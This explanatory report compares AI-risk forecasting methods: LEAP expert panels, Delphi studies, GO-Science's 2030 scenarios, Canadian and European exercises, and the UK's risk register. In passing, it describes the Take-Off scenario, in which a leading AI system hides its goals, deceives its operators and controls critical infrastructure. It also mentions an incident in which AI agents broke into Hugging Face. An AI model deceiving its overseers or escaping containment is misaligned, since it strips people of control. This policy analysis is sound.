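LEAP repeated a question for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In summer 2025 the institute had asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each person's expected level is calculated from the probabilities they gave to the levels. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

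| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are modest for nine months in which AI improved quickly. Some individual forecasts moved further, with 15 per cent of people raising theirs by more than one level and 11 per cent lowering theirs by more than one. Two surveys of different people would have shown only the small net rise. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38 to 53 per cent.

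Surveying the same people each time also makes a small change easier to detect. Suppose 200 people answer each survey, their forecasts have a standard deviation of one level, and the average rises by 0.20 levels. With a new sample each time, the standard error of the change is √(2/200), or 0.10, so the rise is twice the standard error. If the same 200 people answer both times, and the correlation between their old and new forecasts is 0.8, the standard error falls to √(2 × 0.2/200), or about 0.045, and the same rise is more than four times the standard error. New samples would need 1,000 people each to match this precision.

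The target year stayed at 2040, so the second set of forecasts also gave AI nine fewer months to have an effect. A rise despite the shorter period suggests a real change of opinion, but the cause is uncertain because LEAP members can see the panel's published results. The gap between experts and superforecasters shrank from 0.36 to 0.17, perhaps because both groups responded to the same news or because the superforecasters had read the experts' views.

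Panels also lose members. Only 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, so at least a fifth of the original 339 experts missed one of the two surveys. The repeated question was about AI's overall importance, which may be good or bad, so the answers don't show whether anyone has become more worried about a particular risk.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, dealt with risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related global catastrophe, meaning that within five years more than a tenth of everyone living at the outset has died. With today's population that would be over 800 million deaths. The experts answered for two different worlds. In the world of slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the world of rapid progress, by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both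 cognitive and physical tasks. These are the median expert's probabilities:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 per cent | 1 per cent | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 |
| 2100 | 2 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 |

The institute's summary reports a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but far too low for 2030. The 2030 ratio of 12.5 is fragile, though, because an estimate of 0.1 per cent instead of 0.08 per cent would reduce it to 10, and few people can tell those two figures apart by intuition.

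By these medians, at least nine-tenths of the century's risk comes after 2030, whichever world we assume. A five-year study of the same event would have found very little risk. This is a strong argument for asking about distant dates, even though the answers are less reliable.

The panel's slow scenario still assumes progress in AI, so the 0.08 per cent is not a baseline for a world without further progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect a reliable household robot until about 2032.

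The difference between the columns reflects more than the speed of AI progress. A world with rapid progress may also have weaker regulation or more rivalry between states, and the experts may have taken this into account. Their main argument was that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before anything killed a tenth of humanity. To combine the two columns into one overall probability, a reader would also need to know how likely each world is and what the risk would be if progress were moderate.

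The same survey covered a much smaller disaster, a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought there was a 62 per cent chance of one by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25 per cent chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 16 per cent chance by 2031.

The Delphi panel's figures are hard to reconcile with this. The panel gave a 21.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, by an earlier date and with a threshold of a million deaths rather than 50. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The LEAP question required one identifiable event, while the Delphi scale also counted losses that build up over the years and harm to democracy or privacy. The Delphi experts assumed that nobody would add new safeguards. They also chose which risks to rate, and people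 often specialise in a danger because it worries them. A minister who wants to know the chance of a sudden disaster should rely more on the LEAP figure, because the LEAP question was about such an event. The Delphi results are more useful for deciding which of many risks deserve attention, provided that nobody treats the percentages as measurements.

### How quickly the answers age

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners in 2026. It stopped collecting answers on 15 July and published its report in September. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face became known between those dates, so the respondents had answered without knowing about an incident that the report's readers had heard of.

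The delay of about two months was short for an expert survey. The Delphi study took seven months from its last round to publication. How outdated a survey becomes depends less on the length of the delay than on what happens during it, which the organisers cannot know when they set the closing date. The incident could easily have changed someone's view on whether companies can contain their own agents, but their view of an adversary's long-term plans for AI might have been the same in September as in June.

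Monthly surveys have the same problem on a smaller scale. In Wave 8 the median LEAP expert predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median may therefore combine forecasts made before and after that result. Longer-range forecasts can become outdated just as fast. In 2025 the median expert expected a score of 75 per cent on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI models had passed that score by July 2026.

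Organisers can reduce this problem by printing the closing date beside every result and listing the main events since then. They can also ask the same people two or three of the most affected questions again before publication. This would have been especially useful with the 111 practitioners, who answered in July, just before the incident. A second set of answers from September would have shown how the incident changed their views.

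### Cost, depth and the ability to show change

The two designs can be roughly compared by how much expert time they take. At 44 minutes each, 339 LEAP experts spend about 250 hours on one survey, or 3,000 hours a year. If the Delphi experts spent ten seconds on each of their 320 numbers, the first round took about 240 hours, not counting written comments. The later rounds should have been quicker. A full Delphi study may therefore need no more expert time than two or three months of LEAP, although the organisers of this one had to process thousands of comments between rounds.

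| Design | Cost | Depth | Ability to show change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study (Saeri and colleagues) | High for a few months, then nothing | 24 risks under two conditions, with reasons | Shows how discussion changes opinions within three months |
| Repeated panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | High every month for years | A few questions per wave, often for several dates, with reasons | Shows how the same people's opinions change, but only on repeated questions |
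| Single survey (Institute for Security and Technology) | Low | The views of one profession | None, unless someone repeats it |

The experts in November 2025 were mainly responding to each other rather than to two months of news, so changes across the Delphi study's three rounds are weak evidence of a trend. To measure a trend, the organisers would have to question the same experts again a year or two later. They could keep the end date at September 2030, which would show whether the experts had changed their minds about that date, or move it later to keep the horizon at five years.

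For a ministry dividing a budget among many risks just once, the Delphi design is the best value because it covers them all on one scale and records the arguments. If the ministry will review the decision every year, it could ask the Delphi experts the same ten questions annually. That would take each expert a few minutes and show most of what a monthly panel shows about those questions. A full panel is worth its cost mainly when the questions keep changing or when someone needs a long record of who has been right. A single survey makes sense when the relevant people are few and busy, as national security practitioners are, and would never agree to answer every month.

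## Scenario exercises to 2030 and beyond

An expert panel can estimate the probability of a single event, such as an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people by 2031. Planning a department's workforce for 2030 is harder because several things may change together, including what AI can do, who controls it and how many firms use it. Experts may not agree on the odds, or even on the range of possible outcomes, a situation planners call deep uncertainty. Longer exercises therefore often leave out probabilities and describe several contrasting futures, so that the department can consider how its plan would fare in each.

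A probability is also hard to interpret when its reader can influence the outcome. The chance of mass unemployment in 2030 depends partly on what the department does about it, so a single figure would combine the danger with a guess about the response. GO-Science goes too far when it claims more generally that neither more data nor calculation can resolve uncertainty, which it distinguishes from risk. By 2030 everyone will know whether AI progress slowed down in 2028, and forecasters can improve their guesses before then, but a department often has to decide before the evidence is available.

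### How GO-Science made its first scenarios

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) explains how the office made its first set of scenarios, with help from more than 70 experts in universities, industry and government. They grouped 27 uncertainties into five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that are both important and highly uncertain. Every scenario assumed the trends that the office considered fairly certain, such as better models over the next few years.

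For each critical uncertainty, the office then defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, with systems that answer requests under human oversight | Early AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals |
| Ownership and access | Mainly large technology companies | More start-ups and open-source models |
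| Safety | Reliable safeguards that keep pace with AI | Safeguards lag behind, but critical systems use AI anyway |
| Level of use | Part of many daily activities, and the public is positive | Few attractive products, and the public is negative |
| Geopolitics | Partners align their rules, with less conflict | Rules diverge, with more conflict |

Allowing only two outcomes for each of five uncertainties gives 32 combinations. The office called this an unrealistic simplification, but it made the number of possible futures manageable. The extremes also combine things that don't always occur together. For instance, the scale for use can't represent a world in which people use AI constantly and resent it, yet one of the final scenarios combines widespread business use with a strong public backlash.

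The office compared each outcome with every other to remove incoherent combinations. Suppose the experts decide that early AGI could not coexist with low use. The other three uncertainties can still combine in 2 × 2 × 2 ways, so this judgement removes eight of the 32 combinations. There are 40 pairs to check, and each is much easier to think about than a whole future. But checking pairs can miss a contradiction that appears only when three outcomes occur together.

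This left 13 combinations. Experts voted on them, and the office chose five that it considered "sufficiently diverse and interesting". It then wrote a full narrative for each, restoring the detail that the two extremes had left out. An interesting future may be unlikely, and voting on individual scenarios doesn't guarantee a diverse set. In 2026 GO-Science merged two of the five because they overlapped.

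The office worked quickly so that the scenarios could inform the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It warned that it might have missed some evidence and that parts of the work could soon go out of date. The report includes a planning template with columns for "now", "next year", 2025, 2027 and 2030. When the report was published in April 2025, the first three columns covered almost the same period.

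### What changed in 2026

For the second set, GO-Science kept the general method, the number of scenarios and the end date, but rewrote all the evidence and all five narratives. It also made labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty, because the old scale for use had combined how widely people use AI and how AI affects their jobs in one measure. The office now scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 possible combinations, compared with 64 if each uncertainty had only two outcomes. It appears to have revised the existing scenarios rather than starting again with a new shortlist and vote.

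| First set | Second set | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Use falls from 2 to 1; more attention to new uses for existing systems |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1; more attention to the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Use rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
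| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Its risks from misuse and accidents no longer have a scenario of their own |
| None | Augmented Growth | New scenario with rapid progress, good safety and stable employment |

The scores are relative to the present, so the fall in capability from 3 to 1 is not a forecast of weaker AI. Even a 1 in the new set means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The scores are also rough. For example, Slow Burn's score for access to AI is 3 in the narrative but 2 in the annex that compares the two sets.

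Take-Off differs more strikingly from its predecessor, in which AI had spread through the economy and one system had possibly become too general for anyone to test fully. In Take-Off, the leading system has hidden goals, deceives its operators and controls critical infrastructure. The office evidently thinks policymakers should now consider this possibility in detail. But it gives no likelihoods, so a reader can't tell whether it also thinks the danger has grown.

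GO-Science says it focuses on 2030 to stay relevant. The scenarios describe outcomes by that year, such as which tasks people still do better than AI, rather than tracking individual models, which soon go out of date. This is a good reason to describe outcomes, but it applies equally to 2033. Convenience was probably another reason, since departments had already been using the earlier 2030 scenarios and could compare the new set with them.

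Keeping the date left less time to act. Progress slows after 2028 in both slow scenarios, and the biggest changes start in 2029 in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, so the five futures may look similar until about 2028. If a ministry began the three-year safeguard from the earlier example when the new set came out, it would finish in mid-2029, after the futures had diverged. It would have to start before it could tell which future it was in, even with good warning signs.

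Each new scenario also has a short outlook to 2040, which helps a little with slower decisions. In Augmented Growth, for example, the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year. The office warns that outcomes are much more uncertain over this period. An outlook of a few paragraphs is also too short to test a 12-year training plan against.

### Leaving out likelihoods and new British policy

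Leaving out likelihoods stops officials from planning only for the scenario ranked most likely. It also spares the office an argument about numbers that it would struggle to win. But readers need some idea of the odds, and they will make their own guesses if the office gives none. Some may treat the five scenarios as equally likely, which nothing in the method justifies. Without likelihoods, it will also be impossible to score the scenarios in 2030, because no outcome could show that the office had given one of them too much weight.

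The exercise still includes some judgements about likelihood. One of the key findings in 2026 is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level, so the office apparently considers this part of the scenario unlikely. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reported the finding as something the government "expects", although the office had labelled its work as neither a prediction nor a statement of policy.

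Leaving out new British policy keeps the scenarios usable as tests, but it also makes them bleaker than the future GO-Science would expect. In the first set, GO-Science admitted it was implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. Most of its experts thought a good outcome would require new policy, so it included no largely favourable scenario.

The rule holds less well for Augmented Growth, a fairly favourable scenario in the second set. In it, allies including the Five Eyes countries agree on safety standards for advanced AI, and better public services reach many citizens. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and its government runs most of those services, so it is hard to see how this could happen without British policy. An official who tests a plan for international standards against this scenario may find that the plan adds little, because the scenario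 already includes the plan's success.

The two choices are connected because a probability for a scenario without new British policy would apply only if the government introduced none, and few readers would remember that condition.

### Testing a retraining programme

The first report includes a grid of questions for testing a policy. Suppose a ministry plans to spend £100 million a year from 2027 to 2030 on training displaced office workers to supervise AI systems. The plan can be tested with the grid under conditions taken from Transformation Economy.

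The grid starts with what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver. In the scenario, AI can do most remote work from 2029, so the courses would have plenty of applicants. But income tax revenue is falling and welfare spending is rising, so the ministry might lose its budget just as demand peaks.

Next, the official asks whether people in 2030 would call the programme a success. They probably wouldn't. In the scenario, only half of those who lose their jobs to AI find new ones, and the new jobs mostly require manual skill, physical presence or human contact. People still supervise AI, but they overrule it less and less, so the ministry would have trained thousands of people for a shrinking occupation.

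The next question in the grid is who would benefit. Employers still want experienced experts, so a senior accountant might find the course useful. Young people would gain much less because entry-level hiring has collapsed in many sectors.

Finally, the ministry decides what to change now. It could sign one-year contracts with colleges instead of four-year ones and run small pilot courses in care and construction. If Augmented Growth happened instead, with many new jobs in AI oversight, the ministry could expand the original courses. The test can't show how much to spend on each option, but it shows that a four-year commitment to one occupation is risky.

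Staff at the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios to their own field. GO-Science reports that they treated highly capable AI as a given and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They extended each scenario further into the future and examined its effects on patients, staff and the health and care systems. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were credible and complete.

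Using only three scenarios made the work manageable, but choosing them was also a judgement about which futures were likely. A health plan that passed all three tests might still fail if AI progress slowed, for example because the department had hired too few people, expecting AI to do the work. The finished plan is worth testing against Slow Burn too, which would probably take an afternoon.

### The Canadian and European exercises

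*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a much shorter exercise. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. Participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They received a background paper in advance so they could spend the day discussing scenarios rather than inventing them.

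The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They selected five, most of them extreme, because these were harder to deal with and governments had neglected them. In two of the five, humans reliably control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider such control highly unlikely, at least if superintelligence arrives soon, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

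The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, spent eight months on its scenarios. It reduced 25 factors to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. With this many combinations, checking pairs of factors saves a lot of work. For example, the team decided that a full American–Chinese arms race would not happen unless AI had greatly accelerated AI research, and this judgement removed 128 combinations. The team also checked groups of three factors, then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten storylines.

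| Exercise | Participants | Length | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, first set | More than 70 experts; 32 members of the public commented on the scenarios | Several months in 2023 | Testing policy across British government |
| Canadian workshop | About 30 people | One day, plus preparation | Advice on national security |
| CFG | 20 outside experts, none from industry | August 2024 to April 2025 | Informing policymakers about advanced AI |

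The extra time let outside experts change the result. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but experts suggested that a long stand-off was also possible, so the team wrote both endings. Many of CFG's yes-or-no questions have numerical thresholds. For instance, a developer counts as a clear front-runner if it is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Forecasters could put a probability on that, although CFG decided against assigning likelihoods to its scenarios.

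Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Their four scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses, from a stall to an acceleration. The paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to a summary published with the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

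These exercises cover similar uncertainties, but they also share advisers, so the similarity is weaker confirmation than it seems. Hobbs and Docherty both contributed to the think tank's scenarios. Hobbs also helped with the second British set, and Docherty with the first. The think tank also consulted Cass-Beggs and da Mota. A commissioner who wants an independent check should look for people who had no part in the earlier exercises.

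### Can scenarios without probabilities set priorities?

Critics of the approach can point to the three-year safeguard, which is worth its cost only if the chance of harm is at least 5 per cent. If that harm is certain in Take-Off and impossible in the other scenarios, the decision depends on whether Take-Off is at least 5 per cent likely. Decision-makers can't judge that from scenarios without likelihoods, nor can they tell whether the money would do more good in a programme that helps only in Slow Burn.

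Scenarios can identify policies that help in every future. GO-Science calls these "low regret" and gives as examples reducing bias in AI models, improving people's AI skills and strengthening international cooperation. Identifying them is useful, though a ministry might well have thought of them without scenarios. The hard choice for a ministry is whether to take expensive precautions against one future, and for that it needs at least a rough idea of how likely that future is.

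A good story can also make a future seem more likely than it is. Suppose a scenario has six elements, each with an 80 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that all six come true is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. In reality the elements are partly linked, which would raise the figure. But adding a detail can never make the whole story more likely, even though it often makes it more convincing. This effect may be strongest for bad outcomes. The 32 members of the public who discussed the first British scenarios found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities.

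The way organisers choose scenarios adds to the problem. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models are available without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. That makes sense for a planning exercise, but it means that the number of scenarios that end badly isn't a sound basis for estimating the danger.

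The Canadian workshop shows how a scenario can start to sound like a forecast. RAS-NSA's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cites it as concluding that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman AI within five years. Readers could easily take this as a prediction that such systems will arrive by then. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota had accepted that doubts about the timing were reasonable, and argued that even a 5 per cent chance would make it irresponsible not to have a plan.

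Defenders usually reply that false precision would be worse. If experts can't agree whether the chance of Take-Off is 2 per cent or 40, printing "15 per cent" would hide the disagreement and encourage officials to plan as though the question were settled. It might also lead them to ignore scenarios below some arbitrary probability.

Sarma and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. In two surveys of AI researchers that Grace and colleagues ran a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Asking about the same milestone in a different way can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Few forecasts about AGI have reached their dates, so nobody can yet check whether events that forecasters give a 20 per cent chance happen a fifth of the time. A government that ranked its policies by such estimates might have to reorder them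 every year.

The RAND review therefore advises planners to use forecasts as material for scenarios and to prepare for futures that are plausible, serious and difficult, especially those nobody has planned for yet. Defence planners already do this when they prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

This is good advice about what to plan for, but it answers only part of the objection. A government can write a contingency plan for every plausible future, but it can't buy the equipment and train the staff for all of them. The word "plausible" also implies a minimum probability, even if nobody states it. Sarma and colleagues don't reject forecasts, and they think some of the inputs, such as trends in computing power, have predictive value.

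Their review is not a systematic survey of the research, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. The researchers also largely assume that AI investment and progress will continue, and they do not develop a scenario of long stagnation. On this point, GO-Science better follows the advice to prepare for a range of futures, since progress slows in two of its five scenarios.

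A workable compromise is to assign probabilities to the conditions behind the scenarios. The five British scenarios overlap, but they are based on three rates of AI progress by 2030 (slower, continued or much faster) that are nearly mutually exclusive. Experts could give a probability range for each rate, stating that they assume no new British policy.

Suppose the experts put the chance of much faster progress at between 3 and 25 per cent. Whichever expert is right, the ministry should pay for a precaution that helps only in that case if it breaks even at 1 per cent, but not if it breaks even at 40 per cent. The three-year safeguard breaks even inside the experts' range, so a better forecast would be worth paying for when deciding on it.

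## How the UK divides AI risk between two national assessments

The British government estimates probabilities for some national risks and explores possible futures for others, and publishes the results separately. The National Risk Register covers acute risks, which are events that may need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. The Chronic Risks Analysis covers chronic risks, which are continuing problems that erode security, the economy or ways of life, such as climate change. AI appears in both, because the government assesses it as a chronic risk and also considers how it affects acute risks such as cyber attacks.

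The latest register, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, on which the government bases its emergency planning.

### How the register scores a risk

Each entry starts with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event after officials discard highly unlikely variations. One department owns each risk and estimates how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. According to a document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the government's emergency planners gave departments a spreadsheet for these estimates once the scenario was agreed. Expert groups, including one on cyber security, helped keep the assessments consistent.

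Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens at least once in a set period. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) sets this period at two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, and five years for all others, such as accidents and severe weather. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) confirms that the July 2026 edition keeps both periods.

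Departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and weather risks from data, models and expert analysis. For malicious risks, they combine the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into a percentage, using the same intelligence yardstick as the NCSC. Every percentage then becomes a score from 1 to 5. Impact is also scored from 1 to 5, based on seven kinds of harm, from deaths to damage to Britain's international relations. The government plots both scores on a matrix.

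The choice of scenario can matter more than the choice of period. The 2017 register included a scenario for new infectious diseases, such as a novel coronavirus, with up to 100 deaths. By November 2021, Covid-19 had killed 166,730 people in the UK, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). The same register had a pandemic flu scenario with between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths, so officials had considered a disaster on this scale, but only from flu.

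### Why malicious risks get only two years

The government chose the shorter period because malicious threats can change much more quickly. A hostile state may change its plans after a war or a change of leader, and criminals can buy a new hacking tool in an afternoon. An intelligence report on a group's plans for this year is poor evidence of what it will want in five years. Flood planners can look further ahead because they have decades of river records.

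In 2020 Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, defended short periods in general to the Lords committee on similar grounds. He argued that a shorter period allows a more detailed account of a risk, and that it becomes harder to tell which way the risk is heading as the period gets longer.

These are good reasons to distrust a five-year figure for cyber attacks, but not to leave it out. A water company that needs three years to replace its control systems must decide whether the danger after those three years will justify the cost. If the government publishes only a two-year likelihood, the company has to guess the likelihood for later years, and it probably knows less about hostile states than the government's analysts do. The analysts could give a wide range for years 3 to 5 and explain why it is wide.

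### Two periods on one matrix

A score of 4 means a 5 to 25 per cent chance over two years for a cyber attack, but over five years for a flood. The Cabinet Office nonetheless says that scoring every risk from 1 to 5 allows "like-for-like comparison". The table converts each score for a malicious risk into a chance over five years, assuming a constant hazard rate.

| Score | Likelihood in the register | Malicious risk converted to five years |
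|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2 per cent | Below 0.5 per cent |
| 2 | 0.2–1 per cent | 0.5–2.5 per cent |
| 3 | 1–5 per cent | 2.5–12 per cent |
| 4 | 5–25 per cent | 12–51 per cent |
| 5 | Above 25 per cent | Above 51 per cent |

If a flood and a cyber attack each have a 15 per cent likelihood in the register, they get the same score. But the chance of the flood in any one year is about 3 per cent, and the chance of the cyber attack is about 8 per cent. Other things being equal, an official who used the matrix to divide a budget would spend too little on the attack.

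Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords committee that calculating the two kinds of likelihood differently could lead to "a potentially skewed planning and funding system". He also warned decision-makers against using a risk's position on the matrix to determine how much attention it deserves.

Uncertainty in the likelihood estimates can cause larger errors than the mismatch. The committee noted that these estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, especially for malicious risks, which often lack statistics. Converting from two years to five changes a small likelihood by a factor of only about 2.5. But the mismatch always makes malicious risks look less likely relative to the others, while uncertainty can push a score either way. Publishing both the two-year and five-year likelihoods for each malicious risk would correct the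 mismatch with little extra work.

Secrecy can also distort the matrix. In 2023 the Cabinet Office combined some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plotted the average score of each group. If one attack in a group scores 2 for likelihood and another scores 4, the average is 3, which means a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent, even though neither attack was scored in that range.

### The Lords committee and Lord Rees

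The split between two and five years is fairly recent. When the Lords committee reported in December 2021, the classified assessment used two years for every risk. Vallance said, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee concluded that using a two-year period for all risks would make assessments inaccurate, because it failed to account properly for dangers that emerge slowly or are unlikely to occur within that time.

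Witnesses also complained that the method ignored how fast a risk was changing. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, called this the "velocity" of a risk and wanted the government to assess it. The matrix shows no difference between a risk whose likelihood has been 3 per cent for decades and one whose likelihood was 1 per cent last year and is 3 per cent now. The guide to the 2026 register describes scores for likelihood and impact but none for velocity.

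The Cabinet Office had also commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its method, so it was already considering changes. It based the 2023 register on a classified assessment, completed in 2022, that used a five-year horizon for non-malicious risks and a two-year horizon for malicious ones.

That change had little effect on the assessment of the dangers that most worried Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a member of the committee. In a Lords debate in January 2023 (reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament), he argued that two-year likelihoods are not enough for threats that may be rising every year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks. The period for malicious risks is still two years, and these risks include cyber attacks and any deliberate release of an engineered virus.

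A simple calculation supports his point. Suppose a cyber attack has a 3 per cent chance over two years, which scores 3. If the danger stays constant, the chance over five years is about 7 per cent, which would score 4. If the danger doubles every year, the chance is about 27 per cent, which would score 5, the maximum. Doubling is only an illustration, but the short period leaves out the most risk when a threat is growing fastest. The government gives fast growth as its reason for using the short period.

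Lord Rees thought Britain might need to plan 20 years ahead. Few people would trust a percentage estimate of the chance of a cyber attack in 2043, so planning that far ahead requires a different method. In the same debate, Lord Clement-Jones asked why the government had not committed to looking beyond five years. He had joined the committee hoping it would examine extreme risks from new technologies such as AI, and found that officials rarely considered risks more than two years ahead.

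Several peers said in the debate that the government had accepted all but two of the committee's recommendations. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the committee, added that the government had accepted most of them only "in principle".

### More frequent updates

In January 2025 the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) announced that the classified assessment had become "dynamic", with officials reassessing risks more regularly. Some witnesses had asked the Lords committee for this kind of live document, which officials would constantly revise. Gideon Henderson, a government scientist, agreed with continuous assessment but thought a regular deadline was still useful because it forces people to act.

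People outside government benefit less, since they see only the public register. The January 2025 edition remained the latest for almost 18 months. When the next edition replaced it, about six months were left of the two years that its likelihoods for malicious risks cover, counting from publication. A local emergency planner consulting the register in June 2026 was therefore using a likelihood for cyber attacks whose period was mostly over, while officials with access to the classified version may have had a newer one. The government could reduce this difference by publishing changed scores as it makes them, at least for non-sensitive risks.

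More frequent updates would also show how fast a risk is changing, if the register printed the old likelihood beside the new one. The scores alone are too coarse to show this, because a risk's likelihood can grow from 6 to 24 per cent and still score 4.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The Lords committee had also found that the government's assessment failed to account for chronic risks. The government responded by removing them from the 2022 assessment and promising a separate process. The 2023 register briefly described a few examples, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and AI. It mentioned that AI could increase misinformation or, if handled badly, make the economy less competitive, but it did not give AI a score.

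The UK Government published the result of this separate process, the *Chronic risks analysis*, on 8 July 2025. It lists 26 risks under seven themes. One risk is "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence", which is grouped with cyber security and the dominance of large technology companies.

The UK Government explains that probabilities work less well for chronic risks because they persist and affect many systems at once. AI, for example, is already affecting jobs and crime, so it is more useful to ask how much its effects will grow and which other risks they will worsen.

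To answer such questions, the Cabinet Office worked with GO-Science, which also made the 2030 scenarios. Their teams reviewed the research on each risk and asked experts to challenge it. They explored how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or holding workshops where none existed. They then mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

The analysis suggests a version of the method that readers can try in a group. They choose several chronic risks and write a short story about how the risks might combine. In the analysis's example, criminals use AI to design better ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Companies try to hire more security staff but can't find enough skilled people, which leaves many companies exposed. The group then works out the consequences over 2 to 3 years, 3 to 5 years and 5 to 20 years, and decides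 what to change now.

| | National Risk Register | Chronic Risks Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | Medium to long term |
| Method | Likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst case | Research review, scenarios and workshops |
| Number of risks | 95, including eight linked scenarios | 26 |
| Latest edition | July 2026 | July 2025 |
| Next edition | At "appropriate intervals" | Before the end of this Parliament |
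| Place of AI | A factor in other risks, especially cyber attacks | A risk in its own right |

The exercise suits a company that wants to find its own weak points. It is less useful to a minister deciding whether to spend on AI or antimicrobial resistance, because the analysis doesn't rank the two risks by likelihood.

The update interval is a bigger problem for AI than for most other risks. This Parliament could last until the summer of 2029, so the next edition may come four years after the first. A four-year gap is probably short enough for demographic change. Lord Clement-Jones spoke of artificial general intelligence, alongside climate change, as a "generational" risk, but if the leaders of the most advanced AI companies are right about the timing, human-level systems could arrive before the government next publishes an analysis of AI as a chronic risk.

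### AI in the acute register

The 2026 register links AI most clearly to cyber attacks. The UK Government explains that AI can automate attacks, making them faster and allowing less skilled people to carry them out. Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in this edition, including attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that each of these three attacks is scored as having a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, which can mean up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds. In the water scenario, an attacker uses destructive software to make a water company lose control of its systems, and recovery could take several months.

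According to the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This sounds far more certain than the register's 5 to 25 per cent over the same period, but both could be right. The register gives the chance of a particular severe attack, with or without AI, whereas an AI-powered attack may do little damage.

The government has a rule to keep AI risks from being left out of both assessments. Whenever officials update the register or the classified assessment, the department responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it. The rule works well where AI makes a familiar danger worse, as it does with cyber attacks. But it only covers dangers already in the register, and some AI failures may not fit any of them.

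### A sudden AI failure with no attacker

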